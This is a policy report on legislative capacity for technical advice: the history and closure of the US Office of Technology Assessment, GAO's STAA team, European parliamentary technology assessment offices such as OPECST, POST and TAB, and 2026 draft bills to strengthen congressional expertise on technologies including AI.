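Experiments on oversight are rare, so most of the evidence compares periods or places. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Bolton and Thrower treated Congress as weak until the mid-1940s, when it began to acquire more professional staff and stronger committees. In the early period, presidents issued more orders when the other party controlled Congress, as one would expect if they were bypassing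 it. Afterwards, they issued fewer under opposition control, which suggests they expected Congress to resist.

The comparison cannot separate the effects of staff or expertise from those of the many other changes around the Second World War. Executive orders are also public, unlike informal requests to AI companies. But the study does support the view that oversight depends on both capacity and political will, because a stronger Congress restrained presidents mainly when the other party controlled it. The new majority in 2027 will have more reason to question the administration than the old one did, but largely the same committee staff.

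### How scrutiny changed a British surveillance law

Informed legislators can improve a law even when secrecy gives the government most of the advantages. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 updated Britain's surveillance rules. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) changed it in three areas, according to its *Press Notice*. One was the naming of the public authorities that can demand communications data.

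Another was the "triple lock" on warrants to intercept the communications of MPs and members of other UK legislatures. A secretary of state, a judge and the prime minister must all approve such a warrant. The government wanted other ministers to be able to stand in for the prime minister, because Boris Johnson's time in hospital with COVID-19 had shown that a prime minister could be unable to act. The ISC accepted the need for this but wanted tight limits. Under the final Act, a stand-in can approve a warrant only if the need is urgent and the prime minister is either incapacitated or unable to use secure communications.

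The third change concerned large sets of personal data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as public records. Under the Act, once a judge has approved a category of these datasets, an agency can add new ones to it without asking a judge again. An agency could therefore gradually widen a category, and few outsiders would notice. The ISC secured closer monitoring, and ministers must now send the committee a yearly report on the categories.

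The committee's own account gives it much of the credit, and other peers and MPs pressed for some of the same changes. But unlike most legislators, its members could ask the agencies in private why they needed each power, and then propose wording that met the need and went no further. They did this while badly short of staff. They did not need to know how to build an interception system, because the important questions were who could approve its use and in what circumstances, and who would check afterwards.

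The committee had taken a similar approach to the National Security Act 2023. The government had proposed to exempt the intelligence services automatically from an offence of assisting crimes overseas when their actions were necessary for their work. The ISC recommended a narrower defence, which makes it easier to hold officers to account, and Parliament adopted it. Ministers refused another ISC amendment, which would have made foreign donations in British politics more transparent.

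## What did the US Office of Technology Assessment do, and why was it closed?

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 and closed it in 1995. The office gave Congress its own scientists and engineers to study new technologies. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, done to inform decisions.

### Why Congress wanted its own scientists

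In the 1960s Congress had to vote on large government science programmes that few members could judge. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. The Congressional Research Service report *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes both men.

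The 1972 law directed OTA to provide early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms. Besides expertise, the office had some legal power to obtain information, because the law required executive agencies to provide what it requested and let its board issue subpoenas.

Some members of Congress had objected that the existing support agencies could do the work for less. The economist Larry Ruff went further at a 1970 hearing, arguing that nobody could trace all the effects of a technology, even in hindsight, and that Congress should leave the task to markets. His objection is a good one against grand forecasts, but it matters less for narrower questions, such as whether a proposed weapon could do what its sponsors promised.

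OTA had a difficult start. One Republican resigned from its board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office, while critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported both complaints. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, won over members of Congress, partly by keeping the office out of controversy. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks had found that members of both parties considered the office "highly credible", according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

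### From request to report

In the 1980s, a committee chair who wanted OTA to study a question, such as how to make the transport of hazardous materials safer (the subject of one OTA report), sent it a request, usually together with the committee's senior minority member. OTA's staff checked whether they had the people for the job and whether both parties were interested. The director then took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which had six senators and six representatives, half of them from each party. The board decided whether to go ahead.

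A small team of OTA staff ran the study and hired outside contractors for parts of it. They convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people drawn from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Panel members did not have to agree, and OTA wanted "a wide diversity of views", according to Princeton University's archived account of the procedure, *The Assessment Process*. As many as 100 outside reviewers might then read the draft. The director and the board had to approve the final text before OTA released it to the committee and the public.

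The office's reports set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one. In a later study for the Wilson Center, a research institute, Richard Sclove criticised the office for obscuring the value judgements behind how it framed each study.

The board was a weaker check than its formal role suggests. Warner reported that its meetings averaged less than an hour and that it usually approved proposals by acclamation, because aides had settled any disagreements beforehand. OTA's staff also suggested studies to committees, which then formally requested them.

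In 1984 OTA was completing 15 to 20 full reports a year, each of which typically took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost $500,000. The usual figure for its lifetime output, about 750, also includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. OTA had up to 143 permanent staff, or about 200 with temporary specialists, and 58 per cent of its researchers had doctorates. Its budget in its last full year was about $22 million.

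### OTA and missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The Pentagon called it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars. OTA studied the plan several times, and two of those studies show the office at its weakest and its strongest.

OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter, a former employee and future defence secretary, to examine whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot down missiles. Carter had a higher security clearance than the personal aides of any member of Congress and received a briefing on a secret laser project at a government laboratory. In a paper published in April 1984, he concluded that the chance of a successful defence with such weapons was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy.

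The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper because of alleged errors, and several senators accused Carter of revealing secrets. Gibbons asked three outside experts to review it, and they advised against withdrawal. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

Some of the complaints about procedure were fair. An Army official had warned OTA that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, yet OTA published the paper without formal clearance. As a background paper, it did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, had already warned that work on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA.

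Congress itself ordered the second study in a spending law for 1986, which called for a classified report on whether SDI could work and survive an attack, and an unclassified version for the public. The 18-member advisory panel included academics and also executives from defence contractors such as Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI office attended as an observer.

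The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)'s *SDI* (1988) took the Pentagon's best arguments seriously. One was that an outnumbered defence could save more targets if it waited to see where the enemy warheads were heading. In OTA's example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead heading for each of 500 targets and three for each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

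If the defence picks warheads at random, it stops half of them and saves about 312 targets. If it first protects the targets that face only one warhead, it saves all 500 of those and has 500 interceptors left, enough to save another 166. The second method saves more than twice as many targets with the same number of interceptors. But it works only if the defence can tell warheads from decoys, and nobody had shown that it could.

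OTA concluded that, on optimistic assumptions, the first version of the system might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of Soviet warheads. It was more worried about the software. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair, but the first real use of a missile defence would be in a nuclear war. OTA saw a significant probability that the system would then "suffer a catastrophic failure", which it defined as performance falling by at least 90 per cent. It printed the SDI office's reply beside this finding. The office said that the software problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely.

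OTA also noted that technical experts broadly agreed that much of the research was in the national interest. It gave Congress five options, ranging from accepting the Pentagon's plan to returning to the smaller research programme from before 1983.

The office delivered the classified version to Congress at the end of August 1987, but the public version took another eight months. The Pentagon refused to clear the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system, so OTA could publish only their main conclusions and tables of contents. OTA protested in the preface that this "stifles rational public debate". It had enough expertise and access to assess the programme, but the executive controlled how much of its reasoning outsiders could check.

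Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called OTA's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted". Newspapers reported the software finding, sometimes overstating it. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, went further than OTA, which had warned of a serious risk of failure. Shuger, in *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People*, suggested that the office might already have defeated the programme. There seems to be no evidence that the report changed a vote or the programme's funding, but it did give members of Congress and the press an informed second opinion on a programme whose details were mostly secret.

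### The case for closure

The Republicans who took control of Congress in January 1995 wanted to cut its operating budget. They and other critics made four main complaints about OTA.

Closing the office was meant to save money, but it was probably worth more to its supporters as a symbol. It would save about $22 million a year, out of a House spending bill of $1.7 billion. The Democrat Vic Fazio pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its limit, so Congress could have kept the whole office and stayed within the limit. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, said the closure showed "the American people that we can downsize".

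Of the complaints about the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the record best supports the one that it was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. In *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review, congressional staff also complained about delays and about reports that were hard to use. Most of the current staff interviewed usually had time only for the summary. Eight of the 18 reports that the reviewers examined had no index.

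How much the delay mattered depended on the subject. The SDI report took more than two years to reach the public, partly because of the Pentagon. It still came out well before the decision on whether to build the system, which was due in the early 1990s. OTA also gave briefings and testimony while its longer studies were under way.

Packard said that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could take over OTA's work. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, replied that only 4 per cent of GAO's staff had doctorates and that its auditors had relied on OTA for the technical parts of their studies. Later events support Grassley. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002, and it had produced only 16 by April 2020, about as many as OTA had once completed in a year. Congress at first requested more studies from the National Academies,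 which advise the government on science, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level.

The charge that OTA was biased is harder to judge, but the evidence does not show a consistent slant in its findings. OTA mishandled the 1984 paper, and the 1993 review recorded that a few observers had noticed lapses in objectivity. Still, staff from both parties praised its work overall, and its Republican defenders included Grassley, Amo Houghton, Henry Hyde and Curt Weldon.

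The choice of topics may have been a bigger problem. Democrats controlled the House until January 1995, so for nearly all of OTA's existence they chaired every House committee that could request a study. Even if OTA answered each question fairly, Republicans could reasonably feel that it was not answering their questions.

### How close the vote was

OTA nearly survived. In June 1995 Houghton proposed to keep it running on $15 million a year within the Congressional Research Service. The House rejected the plan by 214 votes to 213, and Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the House approved the plan by 220 to 204, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

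The Senate, however, set aside an amendment to rescue the office on 20 July, by 54 votes to 45. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close the office, which the Democrat Harry Reid called "a luxury". Houghton's *In Memoriam* (1995) paid tribute to its staff on 28 September, the day before it shut.

None of the four complaints fully explains why Congress closed OTA but kept GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which both lost many staff in the same period. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA's contribution to lawmaking was less formal and established than theirs. Ordinary members could not request a full report, so few had a personal reason to defend the office. The House had not appointed its half of the board in 1995.

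### Thirty years of attempts to restore it

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so supporters have mostly tried to restore its funding. Rush Holt, a Democrat and a physicist, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to give it $20 million a year. Holt and Mark Takano, another Democrat, each later asked for just $2.5 million, but the House refused every time. In 2016 it voted Takano's amendment down by 223 to 179. It rejected another in 2018, as Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported.

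The best chance to reopen the office came in 2019, after Democrats had won the House. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $6 million for this, less than a fifth of the office's last full budget when adjusted for inflation, but the final spending law did not include the money.

Takano and the Republican senator Thom Tillis also introduced bills that year to fix some of the old office's faults. The new office would have answered simple questions quickly, and any member could have requested a study. Takano's bill had 51 cosponsors, including one Republican. A second version had 31 and a third had 11, all of them Democrats, according to Duffany (2025), in *Bring back the OTA*.

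Takano (2024) again asked for $6 million, for the 2025 fiscal year, or, failing that, a new study of what Congress needs. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats made the same $6 million request for fiscal 2026; no Republicans joined them. The office was still closed in September 2026, when Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, called on Congress to rebuild it.

Money was probably not the main obstacle to reopening OTA, since the House turned down even $2.5 million. Many Republicans still believed OTA had been biased, and some may not have wanted to admit closing it was a mistake. But the Democrats held both chambers in 2021 and 2022 and did not reopen it either. By then, members who wanted technical advice could get it from another body.

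### How STAA divided OTA's supporters

GAO's technology assessment team grew out of a trial in 2001, when Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border-control technologies, and after consulting congressional staff GAO agreed to assess biometrics, such as fingerprints. Over the next 17 years Congress praised this work and occasionally gave GAO a little money for it. In 2018 congressional negotiators encouraged GAO to set up a more prominent office and asked it for a plan. GAO announced the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) in January 2019.

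The negotiators had also ordered a study of whether Congress needed a separate advisory body. The National Academy of Public Administration carried out the study and recommended strengthening STAA and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a science adviser to Congress. It did not consider reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had already given the job to GAO. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, later told a House committee that a revival would not be a terrible idea, but asked whether Congress would sustain something it had chosen not to do for 25 years.

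Advocates of better technical advice for Congress now disagreed about who should provide it. GAO and its defenders said STAA already met the need. Others, including Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, wanted an independent office with its own budget and closer ties to members. Schuman and a co-author doubted that an auditing agency could adapt to cover ethical questions and long-range forecasts.

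| | OTA | STAA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 143 permanent, about 200 in all | More than 100 |
| Full assessments | 15 to 20 a year (1984) | About 6 a year (2019 to 2025) |
| Who oversees it | Its own board of 12 legislators | The head of GAO |

STAA has responded to the complaint about OTA's slowness by publishing two-page summaries of new technologies, including one on AI agents in September 2025. But it produces fewer long studies than OTA did, and its staff also audit government science programmes.

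STAA also depends on GAO's standing with the majority party. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by nearly half. Democrats called this retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld money, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). GAO's head warned that such a cut would mean losing 63 percent of its staff and curtailing its science work. STAA was still operating in 2026, but the threat strengthened the case for a separate office. But OTA had a separate budget, which made the office easy for Congress to eliminate.

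STAA's existence does not fully explain why support for reviving OTA fell, because GAO had already created the team when 51 members cosponsored Takano's bill in 2019. But as STAA grew, it gave undecided members a defensible reason not to revive the office and let them support technical advice without reopening the argument over OTA's closure in 1995.

Reviving OTA would still be legally simple. Congress would have to fund it and appoint the board, which would then choose a director. Congress has done something similar with the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how federal agencies work. The Conference also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress brought it back in 2009 with just $1.5 million.

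## How do other parliaments get technical advice?

While Congress argued over whether to reopen OTA, several European parliaments were running smaller offices partly inspired by it. Members of parliament in western and northern Europe began asking for such help in the 1970s and 1980s, during public disputes over nuclear energy and pollution, according to *Technology Assessment for Parliaments*. The offices' network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), now has 23 members, which differ mainly in who writes the advice.

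### France: legislators write the reports

In the early 1980s the French Parliament debated the government's nuclear and space programmes and found that it could not judge them independently. In 1983 it voted unanimously to create OPECST, its office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. According to the Assemblée nationale's *L’Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*, the office has 18 deputies and 18 senators, chosen in proportion to party strength. Any standing committee or the governing bureau of either chamber can refer a question to it. The bureau can do so at the request of, among others, 60 deputies or 40 senators, so a party can seek a study without controlling a committee.

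OPECST then appoints rapporteurs from among its own members, usually a deputy and a senator, one from the majority and one from the opposition. They check whether the study is feasible, hold hearings, visit sites and consult a council of 24 scientists. Finally, they put their conclusions and recommendations to the other members, who vote on whether to publish them, usually unanimously. A full report runs to several hundred pages and takes six to 18 months. Since 2017 the office has also written four-page notes, an idea it took from Britain. Each note is supposed to take four to eight weeks.

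The people who study the subject therefore also vote on it. In 1990 the deputy Christian Bataille wrote an OPECST report on highly radioactive waste, and the following year he steered a law on it through Parliament. The French still call it the Bataille law. It is probably the clearest case of a technology assessment becoming legislation, although the government also needed a new approach because it had suspended its search for a burial site after local protests.

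Armin Grunwald, who runs the equivalent German office, writes in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (2026) that a clear distinction between scientific and political mandates is central to good advice. Readers of a French report have to work out how much of a recommendation comes from the evidence and how much from the rapporteurs' politics. Pairing a government supporter with an opponent helps with disagreements between parties, but it does little about assumptions that both rapporteurs share.

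### Britain and Germany: an office writes for members

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989 and serves both houses. Bennett (2026), who heads POST, writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that its 13 permanent staff, eight of whom work on research, can produce about 30 major briefings a year. Members, their aides and committee teams can suggest topics. POST checks that nobody else in Parliament is covering the same topics, then takes a shortlist to a board of MPs, peers and scientists that meets about four times a year.

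A PhD student usually does much of the research and drafting for a briefing. An outside research body pays the student to spend 13 weeks in Parliament, where a member of staff supervises them. The student reads the main literature, interviews at most 15 people and finishes a first draft by week eight. The briefing can be up to 3,600 words long, plus a summary that makes sense on its own. It takes three to six months to produce.

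POST relies on experts from universities, so it can cover any topic without a specialist in the office. Bennett considers this an advantage, but nobody in the office may know enough to notice when an expert is wrong or a company has left something out. The method also works better for subjects with a large published literature than for an AI model that came out last month.

The German parliament, the Bundestag, hires an outside institute for technical advice. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) has run the parliament's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) since 1990, under a contract opened to competition about every five years. The current contract lasts until 2028 (KIT, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, 2023). According to a Bundestag data handbook (2025), the office was kept outside the parliamentary administration to bring it closer to existing expertise and reduce the risk of party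 influence.

Committees and party groups propose TAB's studies. One member from each party group meets TAB about once a month to prepare every decision, from the choice of topics to the acceptance of final reports. According to TAB (2026), these members work by consensus. This protects the opposition, but could also let a single party delay a report it disliked.

### The Netherlands and the European Parliament

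The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands works for the public as well as for parliament. It employs several dozen people, is funded by the education ministry and is housed by the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. It chooses most of its own subjects, but parliament and ministries can also request studies. In 2014 the Dutch Senate called for a study of the ethics of digital technology. In response, the institute argued in a 2017 report that the country had rules for privacy but paid too little attention to other problems, such as discrimination by algorithms.

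An institute like this can study a subject that legislators would rather ignore. But members have less reason to read a report they did not ask for, and parliament has to compete with other clients. The institute's main study of generative AI, published in December 2023, was for the interior ministry.

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) combines the French and German designs. A panel of members chooses the subjects, but outside researchers write most of the studies. For example, the climate researcher Johanna Leissner co-wrote a STOA study on threats to cultural heritage. In 2020 STOA published a study by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor on how EU data protection law applies to AI, about a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

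| Body | Who writes | Who can ask for a study | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST | Its 36 legislators, with a secretariat | Committees and the chambers' bureaus | 6–18 months; notes 4–8 weeks |
| POST | 13 permanent staff and visiting PhD students | Members, their staff, committee teams | 3–6 months |
| TAB | Researchers at outside institutes | Committees and party groups | Often over a year; short studies take less |
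| Rathenau Institute | Its own researchers | Mostly the institute itself; also parliament and ministries | Varies |
| STOA | Mostly outside researchers | Its panel of members | Varies |

These bodies are cheap. In the 2010s, TAB cost roughly €2 million a year and the Rathenau Institute roughly €5 million, both far less than OTA's budget.

### From request to hearing: the ChatGPT study

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 10 February 2023 the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB to study its technical, social and ethical effects, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. The committee wanted an overview within two months, with particular attention to education. TAB researcher Steffen Albrecht wrote the study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), which covers the basics of the technology, its uses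 and its possible effects. It is dated 21 April, ten weeks after the request. Five days later it was the basis for a public committee session, as TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) had announced.

At around the same time, the federal government told members in a written answer published by the Bundestag that the science did not yet allow a final assessment of ChatGPT's risks and benefits. That was true, but to start with, a legislator who has to question experts next week needs only an explanation of how the system works and what might go wrong.

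The session shows why a neutral paper is useful even when many experts are willing to testify. At least two of the written statements, *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT* (Klüwer, 2023) and *Expertengespräch ChatGPT* (Rothe), came from representatives of the German AI industry association. Both knew the subject well, and Rothe also worked for Merantix, an AI company. Members could compare their statements with a study by someone with no commercial interest in AI.

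People downloaded the study 8,862 times in 2023, more than any other TAB publication, and its success encouraged TAB to offer short studies regularly. Its effect on law is much harder to find. Germany's 16 states run the schools, and the EU was already negotiating the AI Act, so the Bundestag had limited power over much of what the study discussed.

Ten weeks was also unusually fast. TAB began another short study, on nuclear fusion, in December 2023 and expected to finish it by March 2024, but did not publish it until January 2025.

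### Work on AI in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, TAB presented the research committee with a study of deepfakes that examined gaps in the law and possible technical responses. It has also published a ten-page profile of AI systems that operate software on their own. In May 2026 it was still studying AI in education and whether AI could help people develop biological weapons. EPTA lists a German study of the potential and risks of AI agents among its members' new projects.

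Elections slow this work down. After Germany's early election in February 2025, TAB's monthly meetings with members did not resume until September, and by then several finished reports were waiting for approval.

OPECST took longer over its main AI report. Both chambers jointly requested it, which is rare, and the request was linked to the office's fortieth anniversary in July 2023. OPECST (2024) examined the report, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, about 16 months later, on 28 November 2024. A snap election had interrupted the National Assembly's work in summer 2024. OPECST's short notes can be slow too. In September 2025 a committee chair asked for a study of acetamiprid, a pesticide, and OPECST (2026) considered the draft note about seven months later, on 30 April 2026.

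Public hearings are quicker. On 2 April 2026 OPECST held one on where AI is heading (*Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026), and its members discussed the conclusions four weeks later. But in a hearing members depend more on what witnesses choose to tell them and have less time to check it.

w4mp's guide for MPs' staff, *Are you making the most of POST* (2025), lists two POST briefings on AI in mental healthcare from early 2025, one on ethics and regulation and the other on delivering services. The Austrian parliament buys regular technology monitoring from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which works with the same Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. The latest edition, by Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, came out in May. The academy published a short paper on generative AI in May 2023 (ITA, 2023) and updated it in November 2024. Other offices could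 cheaply update their papers too, which would help because an AI report can be out of date before members debate it.

Most of these studies are about how people use AI. They contain much less about what companies find when they test unreleased models, which is what members of Congress most wanted to know in 2026.

### Do members use the advice?

Counts of mentions are the easiest evidence to collect. According to TAB, in 2023 the Bundestag held two full debates on its reports, committees heard six presentations, and 12 parliamentary papers mentioned its work. Bundestag figures show that committees took the lead in considering TAB reports 90 times from 1991 to March 2022, or about three times a year. Since 2010, a committee other than the research committee has led in 24 of 37 cases. The reports therefore reach members who work on health, the economy or the environment, but these counts don't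 show whether anyone read them.

Members have also praised the office. In one of the 2023 debates, Holger Becker, a Social Democrat, called TAB an excellent tool for turning data into political action. Stephan Albani, a Christian Democrat, used its report on data mining to argue for using health data more while taking privacy concerns seriously. TAB chose these remarks for its own annual report, and neither speaker said that a study had changed his position.

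Downloads are even weaker evidence. TAB acknowledges that its download figures cannot measure how closely people engage with its work, but they do suggest that some studies attract interest for years. The English version of its report on a long power blackout, first published in 2011, was still its second most downloaded publication in 2023.

Influence is hard to measure partly because legislators use research in different ways. Bennett cites a 2023 review by Mathieu Ouimet and colleagues, which distinguishes between using evidence to make a decision, to think about an issue, and to support a strategic or political aim. A speaker who quotes research in a debate may be doing the last of these, having made up their mind before looking for support. A briefing that changes how a member thinks may never appear in the record. POST answers members' questions about its briefings in confidence, and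 if an answer persuades someone to drop a bad amendment, that influence can't be counted.

Most of the evidence also comes from the offices themselves, which have an interest in looking useful. A fairer test would copy the experiment in which staff briefed randomly chosen members of a US state legislature. POST could offer personal briefings to a random half of the MPs interested in a bill, then compare the questions and amendments each half put forward. Nobody appears to have tried this with a national technology assessment office. For now, the evidence shows only that members from many parties value these offices and sometimes use what they write.

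### Closures in Denmark and Flanders

The Danish Board of Technology was well regarded and known abroad for its consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts for several days and then writes its own report. The Danish government nevertheless ended the board's public grant, about 10 million kroner a year, in its 2012 budget. The board became a foundation that has to win its own contracts, many of them from the EU, so it has less time for questions from Danish legislators. The Flemish Parliament in Belgium closed its Institute Society and Technology at the end of 2012, after little more than a decade.

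As with OTA, neither closure saved much money. Both bodies were independent, but so is the Norwegian Board of Technology, which survived and chaired EPTA in 2024, so independence alone does not explain the closures. POST may be safer because it is part of the House of Commons research team, and OPECST may be safer because legislators would have to abolish their own positions to close it. TAB's contract comes up for renewal every five years, and the Bundestag has renewed it each time so far.

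### Research services in Japan and South Korea

EPTA's *Parliamentary Science Advice* describes a world map that two British academics compiled at POST's request, showing how parliaments obtain research. The map includes much activity that earlier accounts had overlooked. Many parliaments outside Europe rely on a general research service instead of a dedicated technology office.

In Japan, the National Diet Library, founded in 1948 and modeled on the US Library of Congress, provides this service. Its research bureau answers tens of thousands of requests from members each year. Since about 2010 it has also run longer projects on science and technology with outside experts, including one on AI, robots and employment that it published in 2018. Members can get both quick answers and long studies from the same institution, but its researchers have to divide their time between technology and every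 other subject.

South Korea's National Assembly Research Service, set up in 2007, ties its work more closely to oversight. Every autumn the assembly's committees spend about three weeks inspecting the government, and beforehand the service publishes a guide to issues that members could raise. Members need questions by a fixed date, which makes the advice harder to ignore. European offices could publish a similar guide before an annual hearing with a technology regulator.

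### Can these offices see secrets?

None of the five European bodies could have used its ordinary powers to force OpenAI to hand over the logs that House members wanted in August 2026. OPECST comes closest, because its rapporteurs can inspect any body that depends on the French state and demand its working documents, except those about national defence or state security. In 2011 two rapporteurs made unannounced visits to nuclear power stations. These powers don't extend to a private AI company, because it is not a state body.

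If OPECST runs into difficulties, it can ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry for up to six months. It could then summon a company's managers and question them under oath. Those powers do not extend to defence secrets either, so they would be more useful against a reluctant firm than against an intelligence agency.

POST, TAB, the Rathenau Institute and STOA mostly depend on published research and on what people agree to tell them. TAB, for example, will probably have to rely largely on open sources for its current study of the military use of quantum technologies. An office could promise confidentiality in return for a company's test results, but it would then struggle to publish a report that outsiders could check.

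These offices can still help a committee with stronger powers, because a researcher who knows how companies test AI models can tell the committee which records to demand. That works only if the committee is willing to use its powers and the researcher is still there when the documents arrive. A POST fellow would probably have gone back to university by then.

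## What would more expert staff for legislatures add, and at what cost?

Congress already has a technology assessment team, GAO's STAA, that does roughly what the European offices do. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers (GAO, 2025). It gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024, about one for every six members. In July 2022 it had 129 staff, 32 of them with doctorates (GAO, 2022).

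Mittelsteadt called GAO's research "glacial" and complained that it had produced only five reports centred on AI. GAO's chief scientist replied in The Hill that GAO had hired more than 140 people for this work since 2019. Hiring does not make a long study faster, but consultations and two-page explainers help a legislator's office that needs an answer this month.

STAA's legal position is weak because the head of GAO created the team and could presumably shrink or merge it without a vote in Congress. A 2025 attempt in the House to cut GAO's budget by nearly half failed (Roll Call, *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama*, 2026), but GAO is still losing staff. Even with the 5.9 per cent budget increase it has requested for fiscal 2027, it would have 10.2 per cent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024 (GAO, 2026).

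Several proposals would strengthen STAA or add another body alongside it. They can be compared by who may request help, who appoints the head, how quickly answers come and whether the staff have security clearances. It also matters what the staff can demand from agencies and firms, how much each option costs and how easily Congress could abolish it.

### Writing STAA into law

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study how biotechnology affects national security, released two draft bills on technical advice. Both also cover other technologies, including AI.

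The first, NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would make STAA a statutory office. Any member or committee could ask it for help. The head of GAO would appoint its director after consulting committees, and would have to give the staff "complete research independence". GAO could hire scientists without following civil service rules. The staff could give classified briefings, though the draft sets no number who should hold clearances. It also sets no deadline for answering questions.

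The draft bill is narrower than its summary. NSCEB's fact sheet describes analysis of emerging technologies "at Congress's request", but the bill's duty to assess a technology's benefits and risks covers only assessments or recommendations that the president or an agency has sent to Congress. If the executive had sent nothing on a company's new AI model, a member worried about it would have to rely on a vaguer clause about research and briefings.

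The fact sheet also says that the bill would "appropriate" $13.4 million a year, but the text only authorises that sum, so Congress would still have to vote the money every year. GAO's planned budget for 2027 works out at about $283,000 per employee. At that rate, $13.4 million would pay for 47 people, far fewer than STAA already has. The figure makes sense as an addition to what GAO spends on the team now. If appropriators treated it as a ceiling, STAA could shrink, even though the bill is meant to protect it.

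The bill gives STAA no new power to obtain information. GAO already has a legal right to most agency records and can sue for them, but intelligence agencies can withhold a lot. GAO's right to see private companies' records is mostly limited to cases such as government contracts.

A statute would stop a future head of GAO from dissolving the team, but Congress could still withhold its funding, which is how OTA closed while its law stayed in force. The director would also prepare a separate item for STAA in GAO's budget request. That would make it harder for GAO to move the money elsewhere unnoticed, but easier for a hostile appropriator to find and cut it. After ten years Congress would have to reauthorise the office.

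### An adviser who can question agencies

NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, much as the National Academy of Public Administration suggested in 2019. The Advisor's office would answer questions from members and committees, help committees recruit technologists and lend them its own staff. According to NSCEB's fact sheet, the office would mostly direct questions to STAA or the Congressional Research Service and do its own research when neither covered the subject.

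The Advisor's most useful power would be to obtain information from executive agencies, whose heads "shall disclose" whatever the Advisor requests, "unless the disclosure is prohibited by law". An Advisor could have required the Commerce Department to hand over its analysis behind the June ban on two Anthropic models, which four House members could only request. However, the draft sets no deadline or penalty and grants no subpoena power, so the department could have taken longer to respond than the 18 days the ban lasted. The legal exception is also wide. It would keep classified papers from staff without security clearances, and the draft does not mention clearances. An agency that held a company's test results might also argue that trade secrecy law forbade it to share them.

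The Advisor would have no such power over firms, so OpenAI could have refused to give an Advisor its logs as easily as it refused the House members.

Companies would still take part regularly in the office's work, through monthly briefings with "contributions from leaders in technology industries". The fact sheet adds academics and says the briefings would be off the record, but the draft requires neither. Privacy might let members ask basic questions without embarrassment and make executives more candid. It would also keep outside experts from correcting the executives, which was the objection to the Senate's closed AI sessions in 2023. Congress could reduce this problem by inviting an independent researcher to every briefing. The draft also lets the office use unpaid volunteers but does not address who else may be paying them.

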